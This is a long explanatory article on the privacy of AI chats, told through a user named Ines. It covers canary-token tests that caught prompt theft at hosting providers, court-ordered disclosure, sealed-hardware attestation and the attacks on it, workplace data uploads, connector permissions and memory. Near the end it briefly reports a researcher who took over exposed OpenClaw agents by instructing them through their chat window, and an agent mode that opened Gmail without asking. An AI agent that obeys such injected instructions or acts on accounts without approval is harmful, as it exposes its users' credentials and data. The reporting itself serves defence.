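Even if Ines never shares her chat, she depends on every company that receives it to keep it secret. In 2026 several such companies failed to keep chats secret, most of them little-known firms that run models for others. The most detailed evidence comes from researchers who planted fake secrets in prompts and waited for someone to use them.

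### Two million planted secrets

A stolen prompt is hard to notice because the thief only copies it. To detect such theft, Moore's team at the security firm Dragos used canary tokens, which are traceable fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the team put these tokens in nearly two million prompts and sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026.

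Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, such as keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the AWS keys worked but opened empty accounts that logged all activity.

Suppose the researchers send one of these keys to one hosting company, in a single prompt, with a request not to store it. If a stranger later tries the key, Amazon's log records the attempt, and the researchers can look up which prompt, model, intermediary and privacy setting the key belonged to. The attempt strongly suggests that someone read that prompt. A thief could have taken the key from Dragos's own records instead, but then strangers would probably try keys sent to all the tested companies, rather than only a few.

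The team also traced the routes that prompts took. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time. The researchers sent some slightly broken requests too. Each intermediary wrapped the error message it received in one of its own, which exposed the chain of companies. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system the team couldn't identify.

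Canary tokens don't detect a thief who copies a prompt but never tries the key in it, so Dragos's results are a minimum.

A used key is also much better evidence of theft than an opened link. Nobody has an innocent reason to search a stranger's cloud account for more passwords, but software opens links for many reasons, such as scanning them for malware. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions a large US provider that opened a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service. The provider had evidently kept the link, but that doesn't mean anyone stole it.

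### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

Dragos found thieves taking data from three hosting companies, which it hasn't named. The earliest break-in was in mid-July. None of the companies knew about the thefts until Dragos told them.

In the largest case, the thief took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and some of those keys were in requests that the company had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the thief was copying requests as they arrived. If so, as KBY Technologies points out, a promise to delete requests after processing couldn't have protected them. In the other two cases, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention flag.

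The thief tested some keys within hours, then listed stored files, looked for more credentials and tried to create new user accounts. He also tried to switch on Amazon's paid AI models. Keys from two of the hosting companies turned up together on one rented server, so the same thief had probably broken into both. On 1 November he began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing computer security, but only to confirm that keys he already had still worked.

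Real customers' requests went through the same systems. Dragos believes the thieves almost certainly copied those requests too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

Dividing a couple of hundred keys by two million prompts gives about 0.01%, which is a poor estimate of the leak rate because it mostly reflects how the researchers chose to spread their prompts. During the October thefts, the rate for Dragos's requests to that one company was 100%.

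### Resellers who read what they carried

Some sellers on an open marketplace for AI models read users' prompts without breaking into any system. The marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, so these sellers listed models cheaply, turned on request logging (an ordinary debugging tool), and read whatever came through.

The sellers that Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to a server as its administrator. Ines's configuration file would have given him everything he needed to try the same thing.

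A customer may not know that a marketplace is involved. Dragos caught one intermediary quietly forwarding some of its traffic there, and the operator later said this had stopped. Dragos also says stolen keys supply some of the marketplace's cheap capacity. Dragos doesn't name the marketplace, so customers can't avoid it by name, but they can be wary of unusually low prices.

### A monitor that opened private links

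Between July and October, Dragos sent prompts containing links to a Chinese AI lab's models, and systems at the lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts. They did so for about two thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. They also opened links in prompts sent to US companies that resell the lab's models.

In one case, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

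Dragos doesn't name the lab, but the Chinese developer MiniMax has since described similar behaviour. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax published a notice on 24 November blaming a security monitor. The monitor had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and opened some automatically. Some of these requests had asked for zero data retention. MiniMax says it has deleted the saved links and disabled the monitor on the routes it has confirmed. It also says it found no sign that prompts or replies reached third parties.

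If MiniMax is the lab in Dragos's test, this could explain the Feishu link too. KBY Technologies infers that the person who posted the link was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt, but an employee looking into Dragos's complaint could have copied the link from a log of links. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

Even on the more favourable reading, the company kept part of a request after the customer had asked it not to. A link may be the most sensitive part. If Ines pasted the share link to her old chat into a prompt, a monitor like this one could open it and load her configuration file.

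### What the companies did next

OpenRouter, the aggregator from the first section, responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosting companies and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one company's entry point for one model. OpenRouter withdrew the status from some endpoints as a precaution, so the 125 include endpoints where Dragos had found no broken promise.

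OpenRouter says that the test showed no breach of its own systems and that it has notified all customers who may have been affected. It hasn't named the three companies it removed. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether those are the three companies that thieves broke into.

OpenRouter says on its help page that the zero-data-retention setting will "ensure" that prompts go only to companies that don't store them. OpenRouter could pick companies that had promised this, but apparently had no routine way to catch one that broke the promise. It is now adapting Dragos's method to check companies continuously, and they must pass a review to regain zero-data-retention status. This is an improvement, but canaries still won't detect a company that stores prompts and never uses the secrets in them.

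Cornelißen lists three other hosting companies that have confirmed incidents. At Together AI, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token, and someone used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts and search them for credentials. Phala put a server into use without its full security measures, and an intruder could read requests while the server processed them. Novita sent some requests meant for its own systems to MiniMax because of a routing error. Some of the dates overlap with Dragos's findings, but that isn't enough to match any of these companies to the three that Dragos doesn't name.

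*302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that the aggregator 302.ai had exposed millions of stored files, including AI chats and business documents. The 17.6 million figure is a count of files, so we can infer little from it about the number of chats or people.

These cases help to show when a zero-data-retention promise is worth having.

| Company | What went wrong | Would storing nothing have helped? |
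|---|---|---|
| Together AI | someone downloaded stored prompts | yes |
| 302.ai | stored files were open to outsiders | yes |
| MiniMax | a monitor saved and opened links | partly, since it could still have opened them at once |
| Phala | an intruder could read live requests | no |
| Novita | some requests went to the wrong company | no, because the other company could store them |

A promise of zero data retention, if the company honors it, protects well against thieves who arrive later, but not against someone already watching the traffic. It also binds only the company that made it, while an aggregator and its suppliers can each read the whole prompt. Together AI has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts, a protection suited to the way it lost its data.

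### Does this apply to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini?

The Dragos test doesn't provide a leak rate for the main consumer apps. The researchers sent their prompts through APIs, often via intermediaries, and the thefts took place at companies that host models for others. A prompt typed into ChatGPT passes through fewer companies than one sent through an aggregator and a reseller. Dragos considers going directly to the provider the smallest exposure available in the cloud.

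Well-known apps can also depend on hosting companies that their users have never heard of. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) mention in *Cybersecurity Monday* that a recent breach at Fireworks, which hosts AI models, affected the companies behind the coding tool Cursor and the note-taking app Notion.

Dragos sells security software and services, so it benefits when companies worry about their suppliers. It also withheld the names of the companies it caught, which makes its account harder to check. But this evidence is better than most vendors' warnings because OpenRouter acted on the findings even though doing so put it at some disadvantage, and MiniMax admitted opening links from requests marked for zero data retention.

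If Ines had used a cheap app whose maker doesn't say where her text goes, instead of a well-known provider's own app, she would have more reason to suspect that someone had already tried her password.

### When a court wants the chats

A provider with perfect security may still have to hand over chats. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and they wanted to examine what ChatGPT had told its users. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention, and it stopped applying to new chats in late September 2025.

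That November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million consumer chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the dispute. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

The publishers' argument was reasonable, since they could hardly show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles without seeing its output. The lawyers also have to keep the chats confidential. But the people who wrote those chats had no part in the lawsuit, and some had pressed "delete" expecting the text to disappear.

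Police requests usually concern a particular person. OpenAI's policy is to require a search warrant or its equivalent before it discloses what someone wrote. In a US child abuse investigation that became public in October 2025, agents instead started with two prompts that the suspect had told an undercover agent he had given ChatGPT. They obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records of whoever had typed those prompts.

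Investigators can also get chats from the user's own devices. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case, agents seized documents that the defendant had made with Claude while preparing his defence. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege didn't protect the documents. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data to the authorities, and that the defendant's lawyers hadn't asked him to use Claude.

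A federal court in Michigan reached a different result that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. It refused to make a plaintiff who had no lawyer hand over material from ChatGPT, because US law separately protects what people prepare for a lawsuit. Neither decision binds other courts, so someone facing legal trouble can't safely assume that a chat about it will stay private.

A company can't hand over a chat it no longer has, so short retention periods limit what courts and police can obtain. But a court can lengthen a retention period after users have relied on it, as happened with the OpenAI order.

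### Running the model at home

Ines could keep her file away from all these companies by running a model on her own computer. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp do this with open models, which anyone can download. A small model on an ordinary laptop might well spot a wrong port number. If she used Ollama, she would have to check that the model was running locally, because Ollama also has a cloud mode.

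Small models make more mistakes on harder questions, and larger ones need expensive hardware. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950. Dragos thinks that for most teams, running their own models is worthwhile only for their most sensitive work. That seems right, since someone also has to install and update everything.

An infostealer can still read local chats on the computer it infects, and so can police who seize that computer. A local model can be less private than a commercial service if its owner has opened it to the internet, perhaps to use it from a phone. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% required a login through HTTP authentication. Some of the others may be public on purpose or protected in another way, so they aren't necessarily all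 leaking chats.

### Servers that prove what they run

Server hardware called a trusted execution environment can keep the hosting company from reading the prompts users send to a large model. The processor encrypts the part of its memory that holds the user's text, so other software on the server can't read it. Even the company's administrators should see only encrypted data.

The user still needs a reason to believe that the machine is sealed and runs honest software. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a check called attestation that supplies one. In a typical design, it works like this:

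1. The company publishes the source code of the software that will handle prompts. Anyone can inspect it, build it and calculate its fingerprint, a short string that changes if even one character of the program changes.
2. When the server starts, its hardware calculates the fingerprint of the software it has actually loaded.
3. The hardware puts this fingerprint in a certificate and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The hosting company doesn't have that key, so it can't forge the signature.
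4. The user's app requests the certificate and includes a fresh random number. The signed reply must contain the same number, which prevents the company from reusing an old certificate.
5. The app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one. If they differ, it sends nothing.
6. If they match, the app encrypts the prompt with a key from the certificate. Only the software inside the sealed machine can decrypt it, so an intermediary can pass the prompt along without reading it.
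7. The machine runs the model and encrypts the reply for the user.

Public logs can keep old certificates and changes to the code, so an auditor can check later what was running on a given day. Few users would do any of this themselves, so the app has to do it for them, and they have to trust the app.

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice offered services of this kind in 2026. NEAR AI says that Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser, runs on its sealed servers. Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 it was testing the approach, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had published technical papers on it.

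### How sealed hardware fails

A matching fingerprint shows that the server runs the published software, but that software may have a security hole. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in November 2026, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, to run his own code on one of the company's servers. On 8 November he could have watched requests there, including those in confidential mode. The company found no sign that he had opened stored conversations from its chat product, but he downloaded account details for about 100 users.

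Phala also specialises in sealed hardware, and an intruder there could read requests for more than two weeks. The affected requests came through OpenRouter, an aggregator. An aggregator can normally read the prompts it forwards, so its customers lose much of the benefit of sealed hardware before a prompt reaches the sealed machine. They depend on the aggregator both to keep their text secret and to check the certificate.

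Miller says Phala was apparently one of the three companies OpenRouter removed, though his source is a post on X. He notes that sealed-hardware companies handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so even one case in three is more than their share. Three companies are far too few to show that sealed hardware makes a service less secure, but the incidents undermine the idea that buying such a service is enough to keep chats secret.

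Someone with physical access to a server can attack the hardware itself. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack on the main confidential computing systems from Intel and AMD. The attacker needs control of the server and a small device fitted between the processor and its memory, and can then feed the processor old encrypted data in place of the current data.

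A distant hacker can't easily install that device, but a dishonest hosting company can, and sealed hardware is supposed to protect users from the hosting company. Ines would therefore do better with a sealed service from a company she already has some reason to trust. The remaining risk to her database password would be small. A dissident whose government can pressure the hosting company shouldn't rely on the hardware alone.

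### What happens to abuse monitoring?

If the hosting company can't see prompts, its staff can't investigate people who use a model to run scams or write malware. The staff also have trouble noticing patterns visible only across many accounts, such as a hundred slightly different versions of the same fraudulent email.

The company could run an automated checker inside the sealed machine. Because the checker would be part of the published code, users could find out what it does and whether it sends anything out. It could block a dangerous request without revealing the text to anyone. But no person could look at the chat to see whether the checker had made a mistake, and a user whose request was blocked could keep rewording it.

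Alternatively, the checker could send flagged chats to human reviewers. That would let staff catch more abusers and correct more errors, but every false alarm would expose a private conversation. A narrow exception, like OpenAI's for suspected child abuse images, is easier to defend than a general one because it would expose few innocent chats. A check for a broader category, such as hacking, would probably flag many people like Ines, who paste server addresses and passwords because something has stopped working.

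## What goes wrong when people use chat tools at work?

If text typed into a chat tool at work gets out, it often harms someone other than the person who typed it. The text may contain a patient's records or a customer's address. The patient or customer didn't choose the tool, probably doesn't know anyone has used it, and can't delete the chat.

Suppose Ines wants to know which products her customers tend to buy together. She uploads last month's orders, including 600 names and home addresses, to her personal chat account. This saves her an afternoon, but if her shop is in the European Union, she may also have caused a data breach that she has to report.

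### When an upload counts as a breach

A data breach can happen without a hacker. *Data breach*, a page on the Dutch government's website for businesses, gives a missing laptop and a misdirected email as examples, and adds that employees can cause a breach by using personal data in generative AI. *Caution* (2024), a warning from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains that this could give the company offering the chatbot unauthorised access to the data.

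Ines's password was not exposed unless someone read it who shouldn't have. The law treats her customers' addresses differently, because the customers never agreed to let an AI company have them. Uploading the addresses may be a breach even if nobody ever opens the chat. A business account can change this if the employer has approved it and has a contract covering how the provider handles personal data.

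Dutch organisations must report a serious data breach to the regulator within 72 hours or risk a fine, according to KVK's *How to prevent a data breach*. They often have to tell the people affected as well. But the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* that employers and employees don't always realise a breach has happened. Someone who sees uploading personal data to a chat tool as just getting help with a spreadsheet won't have the reporting deadline in mind.

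The Dutch authority issued its 2024 warning after several such reports. Computable describes one from a GP practice, where an employee entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. Alston Privacy mentions another, in which a telecom employee entered a file that included customers' addresses.

### A spreadsheet of flood victims

In a better-documented case from Australia, a contractor at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March 2025. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows of data about a programme that helps flood victims rebuild or sell their homes. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the data included names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information, but no bank details or passport numbers.

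The contractor had downloaded the file from one of the agency's systems and used a personal ChatGPT account, which broke government IT policy. *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reports from a parliamentary hearing that the agency's internal monitoring detected the file. But the agency needed the file itself to find out whose data was in it. The contractor handed over the wrong files at first, and officials had to ask several times.

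The minister responsible received formal notice on 7 July, and residents learned of the upload in October, about seven months after it happened. The agency first estimated that up to 3,000 people were affected, but forensic analysts later put the number at 2,031.

The agency has found no evidence that a third party obtained the data, and it considers the risk of misuse low. Yet it classed the upload as an "eligible data breach", which it describes as likely to cause someone serious harm. Both judgements can be right if misuse is unlikely but would have bad consequences. In Information Age's *NSW flood victims suffer data leak*, the criminologist Mandy Turner gives the example of a fraudster who contacts flood victims and pretends to be from the agency. Jon Robertson, the founder of a security company, was more concerned about the upload itself, because the victims had not consented to it.

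A year after the upload, the NSW Reconstruction Authority still listed the length of time the information had been available as "ongoing." The upload was made through a personal account, so the agency couldn't open the chat to check, which made the case much harder to resolve. With a business account, an administrator might have found the file the same day.

Anyone who makes this mistake should tell their employer immediately and keep a copy of the exact file. Deleting the chat first could destroy the best record of whose data was exposed. A leaked password is different because its owner can change it.

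### A thousand documents in a month

In autumn 2025, municipal staff in the Dutch city of Eindhoven put documents about residents and colleagues into ChatGPT and other public AI websites, and this seems to have been routine. Drawing on Dutch news reports, Illingworth (2026) says in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* that most of the data came from departments that provide care and support. The data included CVs and documents under the Youth Act, the law on care for children.

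The council discovered the uploads by checking a sample of its outgoing internet traffic. On 23 October it reported the breach to the regulator and banned its staff from using public AI websites. It couldn't establish how much they had uploaded in total, but the broadcaster NOS later reported more than 1,000 documents in a single month. The council had asked OpenAI to delete the files, but OpenAI had not confirmed doing so.

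In *AI in the Workplace*, the lawyer Westhoeve (2026) attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience. The volume fits that explanation, since it's hard to imagine staff deliberately leaking a thousand documents a month about families in care.

### The cybersecurity chief with permission

People who have permission to use a chat tool can still upload sensitive material to it. In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were not classified, but the uploads set off several automated security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*.

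CISA's parent department barred most employees from using ChatGPT, but Gottumukkala had an exception. CISA described his use as "short-term and limited". The headline of IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* accuses him of bypassing his own agency's security, although the article reports that he had permission. CISA says he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, which conflicts with the timeline officials gave earlier.

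Grassley (2026), who chairs the US Senate's judiciary committee, wrote to CISA to request copies of the documents and ask whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing them. Outsiders can't judge how serious the uploads were without knowing what the documents contained. The warnings apparently alerted officials but didn't stop the uploads.

### How many cases reach a regulator?

Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, received at least 77 reports from public-sector staff of breaches involving personal data shared with AI tools between the start of 2024 and October 2026. Of these, 49 came in 2026, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026). The shared data included national identity numbers and health information. At one after-school club, an employee gave ChatGPT photos of the children to make "funny football pictures" for the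 World Cup.

More staff probably use chat tools now, and their employers may have become better at noticing and reporting mistakes, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that staff became more careless.

Datatilsynet announced in *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) that it would pay closer attention to the problem because of the number of reports. Most of the organisations already had internal rules, so the authority concluded that rules alone are often not enough. This is probably right, but a regulator mostly hears from organisations where something went wrong, so the reports can't show how many uploads the rules prevented.

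Dutch organisations reported 39,407 data breaches of all kinds in 2025, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico’s rond phishing en datalekken* (2026). About 64% of them involved letters. The figures have no separate category for chat tools, and the report's chapter on AI is about criminals who use it for phishing.

*Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) describes what it calls Singapore's first AI-related data breach, in which a company exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses because of a bad prompt. That is a different problem from staff pasting customers' details into a chat, and a category called "AI-related" wouldn't necessarily separate the two.

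### What workplace monitoring counts

*Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports figures from Zscaler, a company that sells workplace monitoring software. Zscaler analysed 989.3 billion transactions with AI and machine learning tools in 2025 and counted more than 410 million violations of data loss rules involving ChatGPT, 99% more than the year before.

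A violation means something matched a rule about sensitive material, such as health data or source code. It isn't a confirmed leak, because the software may have blocked the transfer or flagged harmless text. The number of violations could also double without anyone becoming less careful, if employees used ChatGPT twice as much or Zscaler gained customers.

The violations equal about 0.04% of the transactions. This isn't the share of ChatGPT prompts that contain sensitive data, because the violations are only from ChatGPT but the transactions are from every AI tool, and one message can cause several transactions.

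The headline that sensitive uploads doubled is doubtful too. The 93% rise behind it seems to cover all company data sent to AI tools, a total of 18,033 terabytes. Grammarly, a writing checker, accounted for 38% of the transfers, and much of what it checks is surely ordinary email. Zscaler benefits from alarming numbers because it sells the kind of inspection its report recommends.

Other measurements of workplace use give a share of employees, pastes or prompts, and readers can't compare these with each other. For example, a firm's 200 employees might send 20,000 prompts in a month and paste text into 4,000 of them. If 20 employees paste customers' data into a total of 80 prompts, that is 10% of employees, 2% of prompts with pasted text and 0.4% of all prompts.

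| Unit | Calculation | Share with customers' data |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 20 ÷ 200 | 10% |
| Pastes | 80 ÷ 4,000 | 2% |
| Prompts | 80 ÷ 20,000 | 0.4% |

All three figures describe the same month at the same firm. A company selling monitoring software could cite the 10% and a chat provider the 0.4%, and both would be accurate. Neither figure measures how many people's data left the firm. In New South Wales, one employee uploaded a single spreadsheet that contained personal information about 2,031 people.

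### Rules, bans, business accounts and monitoring

Written rules are the least expensive safeguard. In July 2026, Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office published a guide telling government staff not to enter classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that Taiwan's 2023 guidelines also ban entering confidential and personal information, but allow some use of closed models on the government's own premises. Hong Kong's rule is easy to remember, but staff can't follow it if they don't notice the personal data in a file, just as Ines didn't notice her own password.

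Eindhoven banned public AI sites, and CISA blocks ChatGPT by default, with exceptions for some employees. Blocking the websites doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake, but it also stops harmless uses, such as rewording a public notice. Exceptions restore some of these uses, but Gottumukkala's case shows that an exception needs to limit what data an employee can enter as well as how long the access lasts.

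An approved business account gives staff a legitimate way to do the work. The employer can negotiate how long the provider keeps the data and can often see what staff uploaded if something goes wrong. But an approved account isn't enough by itself, because some of the Danish breaches involved tools that staff were allowed to use, but not with personal data. An employer that approves a tool should also decide which kinds of data may go into it. It might reasonably allow customer records in a business account, but not medical files.

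Monitoring has the best record in these cases, since it uncovered the uploads in both New South Wales and Eindhoven. Both discoveries came after the data had been shared, though some monitoring software can block uploads. Datatilsynet recommends logging how employees use AI and carrying out spot checks. However, logs create another copy of whatever staff typed, and they may show an employer that an employee has asked about an illness. A spot check like Eindhoven's is less intrusive than reading every prompt.

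The NSW agency has also limited manual downloads from its core systems. This probably does more than a written rule, because the contractor couldn't have uploaded 12,000 rows without first downloading them.

### Do bans push staff to personal accounts?

Critics of bans argue that employees will keep using chat tools through personal accounts, which the employer can't see. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited.

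The contractor in New South Wales broke the rules by using a personal account, but might have used one anyway, so the case doesn't show that the rules drove the contractor to it. The case also reveals little about how staff respond to a technical block, because the agency says it introduced controls to block such uploads after the breach.

A better test would compare similar organisations, some with a ban and others with an approved tool, and would include what employees do on their own phones. Network monitoring alone isn't enough, because if Eindhoven's staff had all switched to their phones after the ban, the council's traffic would have looked as though the ban had worked perfectly.

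Employers don't need to wait for such a study before offering an alternative. The Dutch authority already advises organisations that ban USB sticks to explain the risks and provide something safe to use instead. The same advice makes sense for chat tools, because an employee with 12,000 rows to sort still has to sort them after a ban.

Sometimes a smaller file is enough. Ines only wants to know which products sell together, so she can delete the names and addresses from her export and identify each customer by an arbitrary number.

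## What changes when the assistant can open your mail and files?

A supplier has emailed Ines a nine-page invoice, and she wants a summary. She pasted her configuration file into a chat earlier, but this time she connects her Gmail account to the chat tool, which saves her from looking for the email.

A connector is a link that lets an AI chat tool read or act in another service, such as mail or file storage. When Ines pastes text into a chat, she selects it herself, even if she overlooks a password in it, but with a connector the tool can select what to read from her whole mailbox, including mail that arrives next month. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes chats that automatically receive new messages from a workplace channel as they come in.

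### What the permission screen grants

When Ines clicks "Connect", her browser opens a Google page where she logs in, so the chat tool never receives her Google password. Google then lists the permissions, called scopes, that the tool has requested and asks whether she agrees. If she does, Google issues an access token, a string that the tool's software sends with each request for her mail. Google refuses requests outside the token's scopes, so a token that covers only her calendar can't be used to read her contacts.

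An assistant can request more access than its task needs. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026), ChatGPT asks for a single Gmail scope that covers reading, writing and sending. Ines therefore can't allow reading but refuse sending on Google's permission screen. Claude's Gmail connector was read-only in April 2026, but Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* now lists sending, replying and forwarding among the connector's functions.

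An access token usually lasts an hour. The tool can also get a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens "even when the user isn't present" (Jacobsen, 2022, *Use OAuth 2.0 tokens on your website, app, and servers*). Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists the main causes that end a refresh token as six months without use, the user revoking access and, if the token covers Gmail, a change of password. If Ines forgets about the connection after one invoice, it could stay open for half a year. A task that checks her mail every morning would keep the token in use, so the six-month limit would never apply.

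### One invoice or thirty thousand emails

Suppose Ines's mailbox holds 30,000 emails. The table compares what a tool could reach under different choices, using the descriptions in Google's list of Gmail scopes.

| What Ines allows | What the tool can reach | What it can do in her mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| She pastes the invoice | one invoice | nothing |
| An add-on reads the message she has open | one email | read it |
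| Metadata only | labels and headers of 30,000 emails, such as sender and subject | read those, but not the invoice |
| Read-only | 30,000 emails and her mail settings | read everything |
| Read, compose and send | 30,000 emails | also write to anyone in her name |
| Full access | 30,000 emails | also delete mail permanently |

An assistant may read less than it has permission to read. Anthropic says Claude opens mail only when a request calls for it and retrieves the minimum needed, so if a user asks about an invoice, the company might receive only that invoice. But that limit depends on Claude searching well and on Anthropic's software working as described. The permission scope, which sets what the assistant can reach, is a firmer limit because Google enforces it whatever the model does.

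The other 29,999 emails include customers' orders and complaints, and none of those customers agreed to the connection. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so anyone who can read Ines's mail can often get into her other accounts. Read-only access to the mailbox may therefore be more useful to a thief than the database password.

Some apps request more access than they use. *OAuthHub* (2026), a study of apps that connect to Google accounts, found that Canvas, a coursework service, asks for full access to a student's Google Drive but reads files only when the student picks one to submit. The study attributes this partly to Google's scopes, the permissions an app can request, which are too coarse for many tasks. For example, Gmail has no scope for "emails from this supplier". Drive has a narrower scope for individual files, and Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* covers cases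 where Google has asked developers to use it.

For a single invoice, pasting the text or uploading the file is best. A connector makes more sense for a question like "which suppliers have raised their prices this year?", which might take Ines a whole evening to answer by hand.

Disconnecting an account stops new access but leaves copies of what the assistant already retrieved. Anthropic keeps retrieved mail with the chat until the user deletes the chat. OpenAI warns that disconnecting a Google app doesn't delete existing chats or saved memories. Users can also easily confuse disconnecting with changing a permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that a stricter setting changes when ChatGPT asks the user, but doesn't revoke the access Google has granted.

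Both companies say they don't train their models directly on mail from these connectors. But the summary is part of ChatGPT's or Claude's reply, so if Ines's settings allow training on her chats, the supplier's prices could end up in the training data.

### Memory moves details between chats

A chat tool's memory, the notes it keeps about the user, can also carry details into later conversations. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 such notes from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the notes without the user asking, and 35% of the users had notes containing health information. Eighty people are too few to estimate precisely how many users have health details saved. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that companies often present memory as a feature that stores things at the user's direction, which is hard to reconcile with the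 96% figure.

When memory is on, ChatGPT may also use information from connected Google apps to personalise its answers. A clinic's appointment letter could influence a later chat even though the user never mentioned it. OpenAI says some sources and tasks block new memories.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) explains the harm with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, information is subject to the norms of the setting where someone shared it, and moving it to a setting with different norms can violate privacy even if everyone involved had legitimate access. Suppose Ines asks a chat tool about antidepressants in March. In June, she and a business partner are planning the Christmas season at her laptop when the tool suggests a lighter schedule because of her treatment. Her partner learns about the treatment without anyone breaking into her account.

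Turning memory off prevents this, but many people like the feature because it saves them from repeating their allergies or preferred programming language in every chat. Reviewing the saved notes every few months is a reasonable compromise, though users have to remember to do it.

### Assistants that use a logged-in browser

A browser assistant opens web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. If the user is logged in to a site, the site treats the assistant's clicks as hers. No list of scopes limits the assistant's access, so it can usually do anything on the site that she could.

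Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial assistants in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. Whether ChatGPT asked before opening a user's mailbox therefore depended on the mode. These products change quickly, so this may have changed since.

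The user can keep her password from the model by typing it into the page herself while the assistant is paused, or by having a password manager fill it in. That protects the password but not the account, because the assistant can use the account once she is logged in. She can limit the damage much more by giving the assistant a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the site the task needs. A separate profile is a nuisance to set up, and it keeps the assistant from combining information from several accounts.

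### Personal agents with keys in plain files

OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines, suddenly became popular in late January 2026. It can manage calendars, read and write files, and run commands. To do this unattended, it needs credentials for the services it uses. The security company Tenable reports that the program, then called Moltbot, kept API keys, user profiles and memories in plain text files.

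Many users had also left the agent's control page open to the internet without a password. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of exposed pages. The researcher could read credentials for connected apps in the agent's configuration file, then gained full control of its software environment by giving the agent instructions in its chat window.

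Later counts were larger. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* quotes a researcher at Censys, a company that scans the internet, who had identified more than 21,000 exposed copies by 31 January. An OECD incident entry puts the number in the tens of thousands and mentions confirmed attacks. A copy can be reachable from the internet and still require a password, so 21,000 isn't the number of people whose keys leaked, which nobody seems to have counted.

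Closing the control page to outsiders doesn't stop an infostealer on the same computer from copying a plain text file. Encrypting the file helps, but then someone or something has to unlock it whenever the agent restarts, which is awkward for a program meant to work overnight. It is easier to give the agent keys that can do little, such as one with a low spending limit.

### Hidden instructions

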